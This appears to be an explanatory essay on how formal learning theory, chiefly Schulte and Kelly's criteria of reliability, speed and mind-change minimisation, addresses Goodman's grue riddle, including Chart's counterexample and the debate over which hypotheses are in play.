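# Formal learning theory and Goodman's grue riddle: convergence, mind changes and Ockham efficiency

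## What is the grue riddle, and what does formal learning theory ask of a method?

The new riddle of induction, often called the grue riddle, is a problem about generalising from experience. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman posed it in the mid-twentieth century, most famously in the book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. Suppose that every emerald anyone has examined so far has been green. It seems reasonable to conclude that all emeralds are green. Goodman invented a second predicate, "grue", which fits the same emeralds just as well but leads to a conflicting conclusion about emeralds not yet examined. The riddle is to say what, if anything, makes the first conclusion better than the second.

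Formal learning theory is the mathematical study of how an inquirer can get from observations to correct hypotheses. Kevin Kelly and Oliver Schulte, two philosophers who work in the field, approach the grue riddle by asking which rule for forming conjectures would best serve an inquirer who wants to end up with the truth. Most other writers on the riddle ask how strongly the emeralds seen so far support each conclusion.

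### Grue and bleen

Grue is defined relative to some future time t, called the critical time. An emerald is grue if it is examined before t and is green, or is examined at t or later and is blue. It is "bleen" if it is examined before t and is blue, or is examined at t or later and is green. An emerald doesn't have to change colour to be grue. For example, one first examined after t is grue if it was blue all along.

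Every green emerald in a sample examined before t is also grue, so the sample fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two generalisations imply different colours for every emerald examined from t onwards.

That a pattern can continue in more than one way was old news, as Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, points out. Hume had already remarked that bread's having nourished us so far does not oblige it to go on doing so, and in 1874 Jevons collected numerical patterns that hold for a long stretch and then break. The natural reaction to grue is that it is a trick word with a date hidden inside it, and that a sensible account of induction should ban such words. Goodman had a reply, and Norton locates the novelty of the riddle there. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define our words like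 this:

- green: grue if examined before t, bleen if examined at t or later
- blue: bleen if examined before t, grue if examined at t or later

Now the definition of "green" is the one that mentions the date. The two pairs of definitions are the same sentences with the words swapped, so any formal feature cited in favour of green has a counterpart that favours grue. A green speaker would say that green emeralds before and after t are the same in colour, while grue ones are not. But a grue speaker's notion of "same" is built on grue and bleen, and by that standard the green emeralds differ.

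### The usual answers, and a different question

According to the philosopher Elliott Sober, the challenge is to find an epistemic difference between the two hypotheses, meaning one that bears on what we ought to believe. The fact that "grue" is a made-up word is not such a difference unless someone shows why it matters to belief. Goodman's own answer was similar in that it also relied on the history of the words. He held that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have long used it in generalisations, while "grue" has no such record. Other philosophers, including W. V. Quine, have looked for the difference in nature and hold that green things form a natural kind or share a real similarity that grue things lack.

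Bayesians put it in the prior probabilities, and a line of arithmetic shows that they have nowhere else to put it. Let E be a sample of green emeralds, all examined before t. Both hypotheses entail E, so each gives it probability 1, and Bayes's theorem yields

P(all green | E) / P(all grue | E) = P(all green) / P(all grue).

The evidence cancels. Whatever preference for green an inquirer has after a thousand emeralds, the inquirer had before the first.

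Each of these answers supplements the evidence with a history of usage, a metaphysics of kinds or a prior. The learning theorists try to do without such additions. Schulte (2001), in *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry*, wants the answer to "why this inference and not that one?" to take the form "because this method is the best for the aims of inquiry". Grue hypotheses start with no penalty, and if all emeralds are in fact grue, the method should reach that conclusion.

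### From Reichenbach to Kelly

The idea that a method should eventually correct its own errors is older than Goodman's riddle. The American pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce imagined an ancient Greek who has seen the tide rise every half-day and provisionally accepts that it always will. Peirce defended the Greek on the grounds that his method "must eventually correct any error that it leads us into" (quoted in Lin 2024, *Convergence to the Truth*).

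Hans Reichenbach turned this thought into an argument for one rule. His "straight rule" is to conjecture that an outcome's long-run frequency is m/n if it has turned up in m of the first n trials. Nobody can prove that a stable long-run frequency exists, but if it does, the rule's conjectures converge to it, more or less by the definition of a limit. Reichenbach thus gave up on showing that induction is reliable and settled for a weaker claim. Briesen's *In Defence of Science* states it as a claim of optimality, that induction is guaranteed to do no worse than any alternative and may do better. Philosophers call this argument the pragmatic vindication of induction. According to Kelly's *Reichenbach, induction, and discovery* (1991), it had "almost no philosophical following" by then.

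Reichenbach's student Hilary Putnam, though, extended the standard from frequencies to hypotheses in general. In 1963 he used it against Rudolf Carnap, whose inductive logic assigned each hypothesis a degree of confirmation on the evidence. *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference* (Schulte, 2005) describes Putnam as asking whether the true generalisation's degree of confirmation would eventually stay above one half. Putnam argued that other methods detect regularities across a wider range of possible worlds than Carnap's do. The cognitive scientist Mark Gold reached the same notion of success independently while studying how children acquire language. Gold's learner hears sentences one after another, keeps guessing at the grammar, and succeeds by eventually settling on the right one.

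Kelly's book *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996) developed this into a general theory, using tools from computability theory rather than probability. Its central notion is logical reliability, a guarantee of eventually arriving at the truth, given the scientist's background assumptions. Kelly asks what is achievable relative to these assumptions, without accepting or rejecting them. In *Review of Kevin Kelly, The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*, Suppes (1998) objected that examining such assumptions is commonly thought to be part of science and that Kelly's logic leaves it out, although he allowed that a second scientist could do it. The objection matters for the grue riddle because the assumptions include which colour predicates the inquirer takes seriously.

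Schulte credits Kelly with observing that rules which project grue do worse when one counts mind changes. Kelly also devised a harder variant, the "Hypergrue" problem, in which a first colour change at time t can be followed by up to t more.

### The riddle as a discovery problem

To decide which method is best, we need a precise statement of the task, which *Means-Ends Epistemology* (Schulte 2001) provides. A data stream is an infinite sequence of observations, representing what an inquirer would see for as long as the inquiry went on. Here each observation is the colour of the next emerald, green or blue. Background knowledge K is the set of data streams consistent with what the inquirer knows. A discovery problem is a pair (H, K), where H is a set of mutually exclusive hypotheses, exactly one of which is true on each stream in K. A method is a function that takes any finite run of observations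 and returns a conjecture.

Goodman's text does not fix which grue predicates are in play. If there is only one critical time, the inquirer can dodge the question by waiting for it: the emerald examined at t settles everything. Schulte's main version closes this exit by admitting every critical time. Write grue(t) for the predicate with critical time t, and let t count emeralds. In the infinitely iterated riddle the hypotheses are

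H = {all green, all grue(1), all grue(2), all grue(3), …}

and K says only that one of them is true. Each hypothesis is true on exactly one data stream. "All grue(4)" is true on the stream of three green emeralds followed by blue ones forever, and "all grue(1)" on the stream that is blue from the start. "All emeralds" here means all the emeralds that inquirers ever get to examine. Now there is a real problem of induction, since after any number of green emeralds the next one may still be blue.

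A method converges to the truth on a data stream if, after some stage, it always conjectures the hypothesis true of that stream. It is reliable if it converges to the truth on every stream in K. The stage can differ from stream to stream, and no number of emeralds fixed in advance is enough for every stream. After n green emeralds, "all green" and "all grue(n+1)" are both still possible, and whichever one a method conjectures, it is wrong on the other's stream. Schulte borrows William James's phrase "no bell tolls" to say that nothing signals when a method has converged.

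### Why the natural rule is reliable and the gruesome rule is not

The natural projection rule conjectures that all emeralds are green until a blue one appears at some time t, and from then on that all emeralds are grue(t). Its rival in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) is the gruesome rule, which always projects the next grue predicate that the evidence has not refuted. These are their conjectures while every emerald is green:

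| Green emeralds seen | Natural rule | Gruesome rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | all green | all grue(1) |
| 1 | all green | all grue(2) |
| 2 | all green | all grue(3) |
| n | all green | all grue(n+1) |

The natural rule is reliable because it settles on the truth in both kinds of stream that background knowledge allows. If all emeralds are green, the rule is right from the outset and no observation changes its conjecture. If all emeralds are grue(t) for some t, the rule is wrong for the first t−1 emeralds, but the t-th is blue. That observation refutes "all green" and every other grue hypothesis, since those with an earlier critical time predicted blue sooner and those with a later one predicted green at t. Only "all grue(t)" is left, and the rule conjectures it from then on.

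The gruesome rule converges to the truth on every grue stream. It does so one emerald sooner than the natural rule, because after t−1 green emeralds it already conjectures "all grue(t)". It fails only on the stream where every emerald is green. There it conjectures grue(1), grue(2), grue(3) and so on without end, and every conjecture is false. This one failure is enough to make it unreliable. The natural rule converges to the truth on every stream where the gruesome rule does, and also on the all-green stream.

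A sceptic who refuses to go beyond the evidence fails on the same stream. The learning theorist agrees that the next emerald could always be blue, and objects only that the sceptic will never give an answer, even if all emeralds are green.

Following Karl Popper's advice to make a bold conjecture and keep it until something refutes it does not always make a method reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Suppose that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. No finite sample refutes either hypothesis, so someone who waits for a refutation can hold the false one forever, treating each contrary swan as an exception. A reliable method has to switch without waiting for a refutation, for instance whenever more than 70 per cent of the swans seen so far have the other colour.

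### A million emeralds

The gruesome rule fails because it never stops projecting grue, but a rule that projects grue for a while and then stops can be reliable. Suppose a rule conjectures "all emeralds are grue(1,000,001)" for as long as the evidence permits and then follows the natural rule. If all emeralds are green, it switches to that hypothesis at the 1,000,001st emerald. If they are all grue(t), it settles on that hypothesis by the time the first blue emerald appears. The rule is therefore reliable, even though it predicts throughout the first million green emeralds that the next one after them will be blue.

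A reliable method stays reliable however we change its conjectures on samples of fewer than N emeralds, no matter how large N is, because convergence depends only on what a method does from some point on. Every actual inquirer has a finite sample, and Goodman wanted to know what to conjecture on that sample. Reliability alone doesn't determine this.

Reichenbach's vindication had the same gap. If we add to the straight rule's estimate any correction that shrinks to zero as trials accumulate, the new rule converges to the same limit, but its early estimates can be as wild as we like. Carnap raised this worry in 1945, and Wesley Salmon, another student of Reichenbach's, spent years on it. In *On Vindicating Induction*, Salmon tried to rule out the rival rules by requiring that estimated frequencies add up in a certain way and that a rule give the same verdicts when the language changes. According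 to Schulte, Salmon eventually concluded that Reichenbach's argument needs support from pure norms of inductive rationality, perhaps Bayesian ones. If that is right, the means-ends approach to grue has to fall back on the answers it was meant to replace.

Schulte's solution is to give the inquirer more aims. Someone who wants the truth can also aim to reach it soon and with few changes of mind, and these aims do constrain what a method may output now. Lin treats this move as characteristic of a broader tradition, "convergentism", which he describes as "nearly lost in contemporary philosophy" although its standards are used throughout statistics and machine learning. Formal learning theory itself is smaller, and Suppes called it a minor current even within its own area. Lin compares convergentism with three better-known schools, which judge theories by their explanatory virtues, by their usefulness,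 or by degrees of belief. His core thesis is that a justified method must achieve the highest standard of convergence that the problem allows.

Lin's example is whether all ravens are black. He requires a method to be stable as well as convergent, meaning that it never abandons the truth once it has conjectured it. Together, these requirements rule out ever conjecturing "not all are black" from a sample of black ravens, even at the first stage. That is a short-run norm derived from long-run aims, so Carnap's worry is not fatal to the approach as such. But the raven question has only two answers, and the result does not carry over to the infinitely iterated riddle. The million-emerald rule meets both requirements there. It drops "all grue(1,000,001)" only when a green emerald has shown it to be false, and "all green" only when a blue one has, so it never abandons a truth. To exclude the rule,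 one has to count giving up false conjectures against a method as well, as Schulte's count of mind changes does.

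## How does counting mind changes favour "green"?

Schulte precisely defined the two further aims, speed and few changes of mind, in *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry* and *Means-Ends Epistemology*, which both first appeared in 1999. Both papers use the grue riddle to illustrate a general theory. In the infinitely iterated version of the riddle, the natural projection rule is the only reliable rule that serves both aims.

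### Speed

A method's convergence time on a data stream is the first stage from which it always conjectures the true hypothesis. One method dominates another on speed if it never converges later and converges sooner on at least one possible stream. A reliable method is data-minimal if no other reliable method dominates it on speed. Speed without reliability is a trivial aim, because a method that never changes its first conjecture settles immediately, usually on a false hypothesis.

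A method takes its current conjecture seriously if it keeps that conjecture for good in at least one possible future. Schulte proved that a reliable method is data-minimal exactly when it takes its conjecture seriously at every stage.

To prove this, suppose that a reliable method does not take its conjecture seriously at some stage. We take the shortest continuation of the data after which the method makes a conjecture that it may keep for good, and change the method so that it makes that conjecture one observation sooner. The changed method converges sooner on one stream. It is slower on none, because the original method's conjecture at the changed stage was not one it could keep for good, so the original was not data-minimal.

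Conversely, suppose that a method takes every conjecture seriously and that a rival reaches the truth before it on some stream. At some stage the rival has the truth while our method conjectures another hypothesis, H. Since our method takes H seriously, there is a second stream, identical up to this stage, on which H is true and our method has already settled on it. On that stream the rival is wrong at this stage and settles later than our method, so it doesn't dominate.

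In the riddle, this theorem excludes any rule that waits, because a rule that gives no answer for the first ten emeralds has no conjecture to take seriously during that time. But speed alone does not exclude the million-emerald rule, which would keep its opening conjecture for good if all emeralds were grue(1,000,001). On that stream it settles on the correct hypothesis 1,000,001 emeralds sooner than the natural rule, and it does so 1,000,001 emeralds later if all emeralds are green.

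### Mind changes

A mind change occurs when a method has conjectured a hypothesis and, after the next observation, drops it for another hypothesis or for no opinion. Moving from no opinion to a hypothesis does not count. To explain why mind changes should be avoided, Schulte cites the historian of science Thomas Kuhn on the cost of retraining and retooling a scientific community. Avoiding mind changes, too, is a trivial aim unless the method must also be reliable, since a sceptic who merely restates the evidence never makes one.

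Schulte shows that dominance, the standard we used to compare methods on speed, is too strict for mind changes. Take a rule that begins to project "all green" after ten green emeralds. Had it waited for one more, it would have saved a mind change on the stream where the eleventh emerald is blue, without risking an extra one on any other stream. The same reasoning applies to eleven emeralds, to twelve, and so on. Every method that generalises therefore has a slightly more cautious version that dominates it, and an inquirer who always followed this argument would never generalise. A reliable method can be undominated on mind changes only where the evidence is bound to settle the question eventually, and there the method must wait until it does.

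Schulte therefore compares reliable methods by the largest number of mind changes that any possible stream can force on each. A method minimaxes mind changes if no reliable method has a smaller maximum.

The defence for using dominance for speed and worst cases for mind changes is that the other combinations cannot be satisfied in a real problem of induction. Without that defence, the choice might look like picking whichever test gives the right answer. Minimising worst-case convergence time would require a deadline by which the evidence decides, and the infinitely iterated riddle has none. Counting false conjectures instead of mind changes also fails, because once a reliable method has settled on "all green", any number of green emeralds can appear before a blue one, and each adds an error.

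### Why only the natural rule passes

Suppose an inquirer has seen one green emerald and conjectures that all emeralds are grue(3). The next two are also green. The third emerald refutes grue(3), so the inquirer switches to "all green". The seventh emerald is then blue, which refutes "all green" as well.

| Emerald | Colour | Rule that projects grue(3) | Natural rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | green | all grue(3) | all green |
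| 2 | green | all grue(3) | all green |
| 3 | green | all green (one change) | all green |
| 4 to 6 | green | all green | all green |
| 7 | blue | all grue(7) (two changes) | all grue(7) (one change) |

Proposition 11 in *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry*, which Schulte marks "with Kevin Kelly", extends this to the infinitely iterated riddle. There, the natural projection rule is the only reliable and data-minimal rule that minimises the maximum number of mind changes.

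The natural rule meets all three conditions. It is reliable, as shown above. It is data-minimal because it would keep "all green" forever on a stream of green emeralds and never drops "all grue(t)" once a blue emerald has established it. It changes hypothesis at most once. No reliable method can guarantee fewer changes, because if every emerald is green, the method must conjecture "all green" at some point, and a later emerald may still turn out blue.

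Take any rule that meets the three conditions, and let m be the smallest number of green emeralds after which it conjectures "all green". Such a number exists because the rule is reliable. Suppose m is greater than zero. A data-minimal rule never withholds a conjecture, so after m−1 green emeralds the rule conjectured a grue hypothesis. It drops that hypothesis at the m-th emerald, which is one mind change, and a later blue emerald could force another. But the rule makes at most one change, so m must be zero, and the rule starts with "all green". It keeps this conjecture while the emeralds stay green, because it takes the conjecture seriously and "all green" is true on only the all-green stream. When a blue emerald appears at t, the only hypothesis left to adopt is "all grue(t)". The rule is therefore the natural rule.

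Counting mind changes excludes grue because, on a sample of green emeralds, a reliable rule that changes its mind at most once can only conjecture "all green" or make no conjecture. But the count doesn't limit how long a rule can wait. A rule that offers no opinion on the first million green emeralds and then projects green also changes its mind at most once, and only the speed criterion excludes it. In Schulte's later summary, minimising mind changes determines the "what" of a generalisation and leaves the "when" open.

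One can also count wrong predictions. In *Three Applications of Means-Ends Epistemology*, Schulte imagines a demon who picks the colour of the next emerald and an inquirer who is penalised for each wrong prediction. He states that the natural rule is the only reliable one that never makes more than one wrong prediction. But if the predictions concern only the next emerald, this test can fail to separate rules that differ in how many mind changes they need. A rule that projects grue(10) for the first five emeralds and then switches to "all green" makes the same predictions about each next emerald as the natural rule, yet it may need two mind changes.

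### Where the advantage comes from

The result holds because the first blue emerald establishes one of the grue hypotheses, while no finite number of green emeralds establishes "all green". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes each grue hypothesis as both verifiable and refutable, and "all green" as only refutable.

The two kinds of mistake therefore have different consequences. If someone wrongly projects green, a blue emerald both exposes the error and establishes the right answer, so no later emerald can overturn the new conjecture. Someone who wrongly projects grue(t) may have to retreat to "all green", which the next emerald can overturn.

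Minimising the worst case can conflict with minimising the expected number of mind changes. If an inquirer assigns "all grue(1,000,001)" a probability above one half, the million-emerald rule has the lower expected number, since it saves one mind change on that stream and adds at most one on any other. Schulte leaves expected values out of the analysis because they would make the best method depend on personal probabilities, and he wants a comparison that depends only on the structure of the problem. This is a reason to prefer a different standard, but it won't persuade an inquirer who really has those probabilities. Schulte also answers the complaint that minimaxing is too timid by pointing out that a data-minimal method always holds a conjecture it may never have to drop, so the best case remains possible.

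Schulte applies the same argument to whether a particle he calls Ω exists, assuming that experiments will eventually detect it if it does. A detection would settle the question, but failed experiments never can. A physicist who starts out believing in Ω must give up that belief after enough failures, and if a better accelerator then finds Ω, she changes her mind a second time. Denying Ω until someone detects it takes at most one change, and is again the only reliable and data-minimal rule that minimises the worst-case number of mind changes. Schulte also applies the argument to a possible reaction from actual physics, in which two neutrons would turn into two protons and two electrons. Any rule guaranteed to reach the right answer with at most one mind change must conjecture that the reaction is forbidden, or offer no opinion, until an experiment detects it.

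Schulte reads the Ω result as a version of Ockham's razor that covers only things an experiment could detect. A physicist with the same aims may have to posit hidden particles, because the conservation laws that fit the observed reactions most closely sometimes require them.

### Feathers

Schulte uses branching structures called feathers, which he takes from Kelly, to measure how many mind changes a problem forces. Background knowledge K is a 0-feather for a hypothesis H if H is false on some stream in K, so an inquirer who starts with H may have to change at least once. K is an (n+1)-feather for H if it contains a stream on which H is false and another hypothesis H′ is true, and at every stage along this stream the remaining possibilities form an n-feather for H′. The demon can show the inquirer this stream until the inquirer gives up H for H′, as reliability demands, and can then force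 n+1 more changes. If K is an n-feather for H, every reliable method that starts with H therefore needs at least n+1 changes in the worst case. In the infinitely iterated riddle, K is a 0-feather for "all green" but not a 1-feather, because every other stream contains a blue emerald, which settles which hypothesis is true. K is a 1-feather for each "all grue(t)", because the demon can show green emeralds until the inquirer accepts "all green" and then produce a blue one.

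### Changing which grue predicates are in play

These results depend on which streams K allows, and Schulte works through several alternatives. In the one-shot riddle, which has a single grue predicate, a rule that waits until t never changes its mind, so minimaxing favours waiting. Speed favours the natural rule over waiting, because the natural rule is never later than the waiting rule and is right from the start if all emeralds are green. But the rule that starts with "all grue" is right from the start if all emeralds are grue. Both rules are data-minimal and risk exactly one mind change at t, so the speed criterion leaves green and grue tied. The inquirer also has to choose between speed and stability, and waiting is much more attractive if t is tomorrow than if it is twenty years away.

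Now suppose there are m grue predicates, with critical times 1 to m. As before, waiting until time m avoids all mind changes. If the inquirer puts speed first and counts mind changes only to choose among data-minimal rules, two rules remain. One is the natural rule. The other projects grue(m), the predicate with the latest critical time, until the evidence refutes it. When m is 3, there are four possible streams. For each opening conjecture, the table gives a run of emeralds that produces the worst case, assuming the inquirer chooses as well as possible afterwards.

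| Opening conjecture | Emeralds | Later conjectures | Mind changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| all green | green, green, blue | all grue(3) | 1 |
| all grue(3) | green, green, green | all green | 1 |
| all grue(2) | green, green, blue | all green, then all grue(3) | 2 |
| all grue(1) | green, green, blue | all green, then all grue(3) | 2 |

Guessing "all grue(2)" may lead to a second wrong guess, because two green emeralds refute it but leave both "all green" and "all grue(3)" open. Guessing "all grue(3)" avoids this problem because the green emerald that refutes it also establishes "all green".

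The tie holds for every finite m. If the last critical time were a billion, these criteria would still permit an inquirer to project grue(1,000,000,000) through 999,999,999 green emeralds. The criteria favour green only when there is no last critical time. Schulte sets no last critical time because an inquirer who reaches time m may well start to consider grue(m+1). This is plausible, but the verdict for green then depends on a claim about which hypotheses an inquirer should consider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same analysis can even favour grue with other sets of predicates.

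Allowing more colour changes helps green. Suppose the emeralds can switch between green and blue up to n times, counting a blue first emerald as a switch, so that n = 1 gives the infinitely iterated riddle. Each hypothesis specifies one complete stream. An inquirer who always conjectures that the current colour will continue needs at most n mind changes, one per switch. An inquirer who projects a future switch after seeing only green emeralds can need n+1, because the demon can supply green emeralds until the inquirer changes to "all green" and then still use all n switches. Hence the only data-minimal way to minimax is to conjecture "all green" as long as every observed emerald is green. When n is 2 or more, finite evidence can no longer establish "all grue(t)", since blue may turn back to green. Green keeps its advantage because the demon has to use up a switch to change to blue but not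 to show another green emerald.

In Kelly's Hypergrue problem, where a first switch at t can be followed by up to t more, counting mind changes does not help to choose between reliable methods. Projecting the current colour is again a reliable solution. But suppose a reliable method never needs more than n mind changes. The demon shows at least n+1 green emeralds, continuing until the method yields "all green", and then switches colour. It now has more than n switches left, and can make each one just after the method has accepted that the current colour will last, so the method can be forced to change its mind more than n times. Every reliable method therefore has an unlimited worst case. Minimaxing cannot rank them, and a rule that projects grue for the first million emeralds does no worse by this standard than one that projects green.

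Learning theorists have refined the count to deal with such cases. One refinement uses infinite ordinals as bounds where no finite number will do. In another, Luo and Schulte's *Mind Change Efficient Learning* requires a learner to minimise mind changes both in the whole problem and in the subproblems that remain after some evidence. In Hypergrue this requirement guides the inquirer from the first blue emerald onwards, even with finite counts. If that emerald appears at t, at most t switches remain, and the inquirer does best to project blue.

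## Does this break the symmetry between green and grue, or assume it away?

If Goodman is right about formal arguments for green, a grue speaker should also be able to defend grue by counting mind changes. Schulte denies this. He holds that a grue speaker who faces the same problem will count mind changes the same way and reach the same answer.

### The same advice in other words

Reliability, speed and the number of mind changes all depend on which finite samples, together with the background knowledge, entail or refute which hypotheses. A correct translation preserves entailment, so Schulte concludes that the verdict cannot depend on the language used to state the evidence and the hypotheses.

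Suppose a grue speaker uses 3 as the critical time, and so calls the first two green emeralds grue and every later green emerald bleen. Our "all emeralds are green" becomes "all emeralds are grue before 3 and bleen from 3 on", and Schulte states the optimal conjecture for grue speakers in this form. Under the criteria, the speaker should expect a bleen emerald after two grue ones. This is the prediction that the next emerald will be green, although it sounds like a prediction of change.

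The speaker can check the advice without translating it back into green and blue. If they open with "all grue", the third emerald may turn out to be bleen. If bleen emeralds keep coming, the speaker must eventually conjecture that they always will, and a grue emerald at 7 then forces a second change of mind. Opening with "grue before 3 and bleen from 3 on" never requires more than one change.

So the argument does not depend on the word "green", but the hypotheses look quite different in the two vocabularies. The table shows those still possible after two green emeralds have refuted grue(1) and grue(2).

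| Hypothesis | In green and blue | In grue and bleen |
|---|---|---|
| all green | green forever | grue, grue, then bleen forever |
| all grue(3) | green, green, then blue forever | grue forever |
| all grue(4) | three green, then blue forever | grue, grue, bleen, then grue forever |
| all grue(5) | four green, then blue forever | grue, grue, bleen, bleen, then grue forever |

The list of hypotheses is simple to state in green and blue, because the colour of successive emeralds changes at most once. In grue and bleen, a run that turns bleen at 3 can return to grue at any later time, but a run that is still grue at 3 has to stay grue. A grue speaker who drew up a list from scratch would have no obvious reason to allow a later change in the first case but not in the second. Schulte acknowledges that the asymmetries he relies on depend on "a pragmatic factor", the choice of hypotheses that the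 inquirer is willing to entertain.

### A riddle in which the criteria select grue

In 2000 David Chart published a riddle in which Schulte's own criteria select "all emeralds are grue" on a sample of green emeralds. Schulte, in *What To Believe and What To Take Seriously*, describes Chart's predicates as "gruegr", meaning green up to some point, blue for a while after it, and green for good from then on. The following small riddle uses predicates of this kind to get the same result, though it is an illustration and not Chart's own construction. Its hypotheses are:

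- all green
- all grue(3)
- for each s above 3: green before 3, blue from 3 until s, and green from s on

All of these hypotheses make the first two emeralds green, so those emeralds don't help the inquirer choose between them. Suppose she first conjectures "all grue(3)". If the third emerald is green, only "all green" remains. If it is blue, she keeps her conjecture. If a green emerald then appears at some later s, only the hypothesis that green returns at s remains. In every case she changes her mind at most once.

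Now suppose she opens with "all green" and the third emerald is blue, so she has to give up her conjecture. If the emeralds stay blue, she must eventually accept "all grue(3)", because otherwise she would miss the truth on the stream where every later emerald is blue. Once she has accepted it, a green emerald would force her to change her mind a second time.

In the infinitely iterated riddle, "all green" is the safe first conjecture because no finite sample establishes it. Here a green third emerald establishes "all green", while no finite sample can establish "all grue(3)". In terms of feathers, K is now a 1-feather for "all green" and only a 0-feather for "all grue(3)".

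The two hypotheses have changed places. If we take the last column of the table and write "green" for "grue" and "blue" for "bleen", we get the list of hypotheses in the illustration. Swapping green and blue from the third emerald on turns what remains of the infinitely iterated riddle after two green emeralds into a riddle that favours grue. Applied line by line, the same swap turns the proof that only the natural rule meets Schulte's three conditions into a proof that only the rule opening with "all grue(3)" meets them. The swap can come at any point. If it comes at the 1,000,001st emerald, an inquirer who follows the criteria and has seen a million green emeralds will expect blue ones from then on.

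Translation gives new names to the same streams, so the inquirer goes on expecting the same stones, whereas swapping colours replaces some streams with others. The inquirer in the illustration thinks that green may return after blue, and she has ruled out three green emeralds followed by a blue one. Translation therefore leaves the verdict unchanged, but someone still has to decide which streams are possible, and that decision can reverse the verdict.

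### Lists that treat the colours alike

If the list of hypotheses is symmetric between green and grue, a language-invariant criterion cannot favour green. Suppose that swapping green and blue from the third emerald on maps the list onto itself. Every method then has a mirror image, which does on each swapped stream what the original does on the unswapped one, with the conjectures swapped too. The two methods converge equally fast and change their minds equally often on corresponding streams, so any criterion based on such counts must rate them the same. But after two green emeralds, the natural rule conjectures "all green" and its mirror image conjectures "all grue(3)". No criterion that is invariant under translation can therefore select the natural rule alone on such a list. The invariance that clears Schulte of favouring a vocabulary thus also means that his preference for green comes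 from his list of hypotheses.

One such list has a separate hypothesis for each stream with finitely many colour changes. A swap at t adds or removes only the colour change at t, so the number of changes stays finite for any t. Projecting the current colour is reliable here too, but no reliable method has a finite worst-case number of mind changes, because the demon can always switch the colour again. Minimaxing mind changes therefore gives no reason to prefer green or grue.

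The refinements that help with Kelly's Hypergrue problem do not help when any finite number of changes is possible. Hypergrue has an infinite ordinal as its mind-change bound, as Schulte notes, and a first blue emerald limits what can follow. Here, the problem that remains after a sample always has the same structure as the original, so no bound of either sort can decrease as evidence comes in. Speed doesn't separate the natural rule from its mirror image either, because the current conjecture of each rule could always be its final one.

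Reliability still excludes the gruesome rule, which always predicts that the next emerald will be blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes its claim about language invariance for exactly this comparison, and the claim holds up well there because grue speakers would also agree that the gruesome rule can miss the truth. The million-emerald rule, however, passes every test that this larger space allows.

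Schulte discusses a version of the riddle with at most n colour changes, where counting mind changes favours green. He writes that stating the limit in blue-green changes does not privilege green but is "just convenient". It is convenient in that a grue speaker could describe the same set of streams, but at greater length. But a limit of n grue-bleen changes picks out a different set. Suppose the critical time is 3, n is 1, and a first emerald that is bleen counts as a change. Then the two sets share only "all green" and "all grue(3)". The grue-bleen limit rules out three green emeralds followed by blue ones, which the blue-green limit allowed, because that stream goes from grue to bleen and back. It allows two green emeralds, one blue and then green forever, which the blue-green limit ruled out. Under the grue-bleen limit, the criteria favour grue after two green emeralds, for every n. The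 two ways of counting yield the same streams only if we drop the limit and require just that the number of changes be finite, and then the criteria no longer favour green.

Schulte also leaves out the hypotheses "all emeralds are bleen(t)", which make emeralds blue before t and green afterwards. He does so for simplicity, expecting no further philosophical insight from them. If we add them, a blue first emerald no longer shows that all emeralds are blue, since green ones may follow. A rule that waits for the first emerald and then projects its colour needs at most one mind change, while any rule that conjectures something beforehand can need two. Among the latter, a rule that starts with "all grue(3)" has the same worst case as the natural rule, two changes. Luo and Schulte's requirement that a method also do well in each remaining subproblem breaks this tie, since after one green emerald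 the inquirer faces a copy of the infinitely iterated riddle. The preference for green can therefore survive some additions to the list of hypotheses, but it may need a stronger criterion.

### Choosing a hypothesis and choosing the list

Schulte calls Chart's construction "rigorous and correct" but draws a different conclusion from it. He thinks it proves that the means-ends approach has no bias towards green and blue. Confirmation theorists have looked for a relation between a hypothesis and the evidence, whereas Schulte proposes a relation between a hypothesis, the evidence and the set of alternatives. He regards the question of what to infer from a sample of green emeralds as incomplete until someone specifies the alternatives. "All green" can then be the best conjecture for one set and "all grue" for another, without contradiction.

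Chart concluded that "means-ends epistemology does not resolve Goodman's problem" and wanted to ask about the problem-space in which a hypothesis appears. Schulte answers that this is a separate problem, which other philosophers have discussed in different terms. Popper looked for a criterion to separate hypotheses worth testing from the rest, and Carl Hempel asked which claims have cognitive significance. Kuhn held that a scientist's current paradigm limits which theories are acceptable. Gilbert Harman put the problem most directly, asking which hypotheses to take seriously. Schulte's analysis would still be useful if this problem were solved, because there will almost always be more than one serious hypothesis.

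Schulte adds that he never defended a particular list, so a complaint that his list is biased does not address his position. He took the hypotheses from Goodman's writings, where, as far as he knows, the gruegr predicates do not occur. He had already mentioned such predicates in a footnote to the paper that Chart criticised, and he says that his two papers together analyse seven versions of the riddle.

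Separating the two problems is reasonable, but it makes the result weaker as an answer to Goodman. Schulte's criteria favour projecting green only if the gruegr hypotheses have already been excluded. Fidelity to Goodman's text explains why a paper about Goodman uses a certain list, but it gives someone looking at emeralds no reason to think that the true stream is on that list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that nothing in the argument treats grue generalisations as inferior from the start. This is correct for the hypotheses on the list, but the gruegr ones are excluded before the first emerald appears. Schulte mentions simplicity, testworthiness, aesthetic appeal and historical context as possible justifications for such exclusions, but leaves the question open. An appeal to historical context would be close to Goodman's own appeal to entrenchment, which the learning theorists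 had hoped to do without.

Steel's *Testability and Ockham's Razor* (2009) compares formal learning theory with statistical learning theory, which connects an idea similar to Popper's degrees of testability with low expected error in prediction. Steel shows that the two theories give exactly the same result for a class of problems that includes Goodman's riddle. This agreement makes the criteria look less arbitrary, but it does not help with the choice of list, because it concerns problems that someone has already specified.

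### Steel and Howson on Hume

In 2010 Daniel Steel made the larger claim that formal learning theory answers Hume's problem of induction. Colin Howson used grue to attack that claim the following year, and Steel replied. Kaiser (2018) reconstructs the exchange in *Sur le problème de l'induction*.

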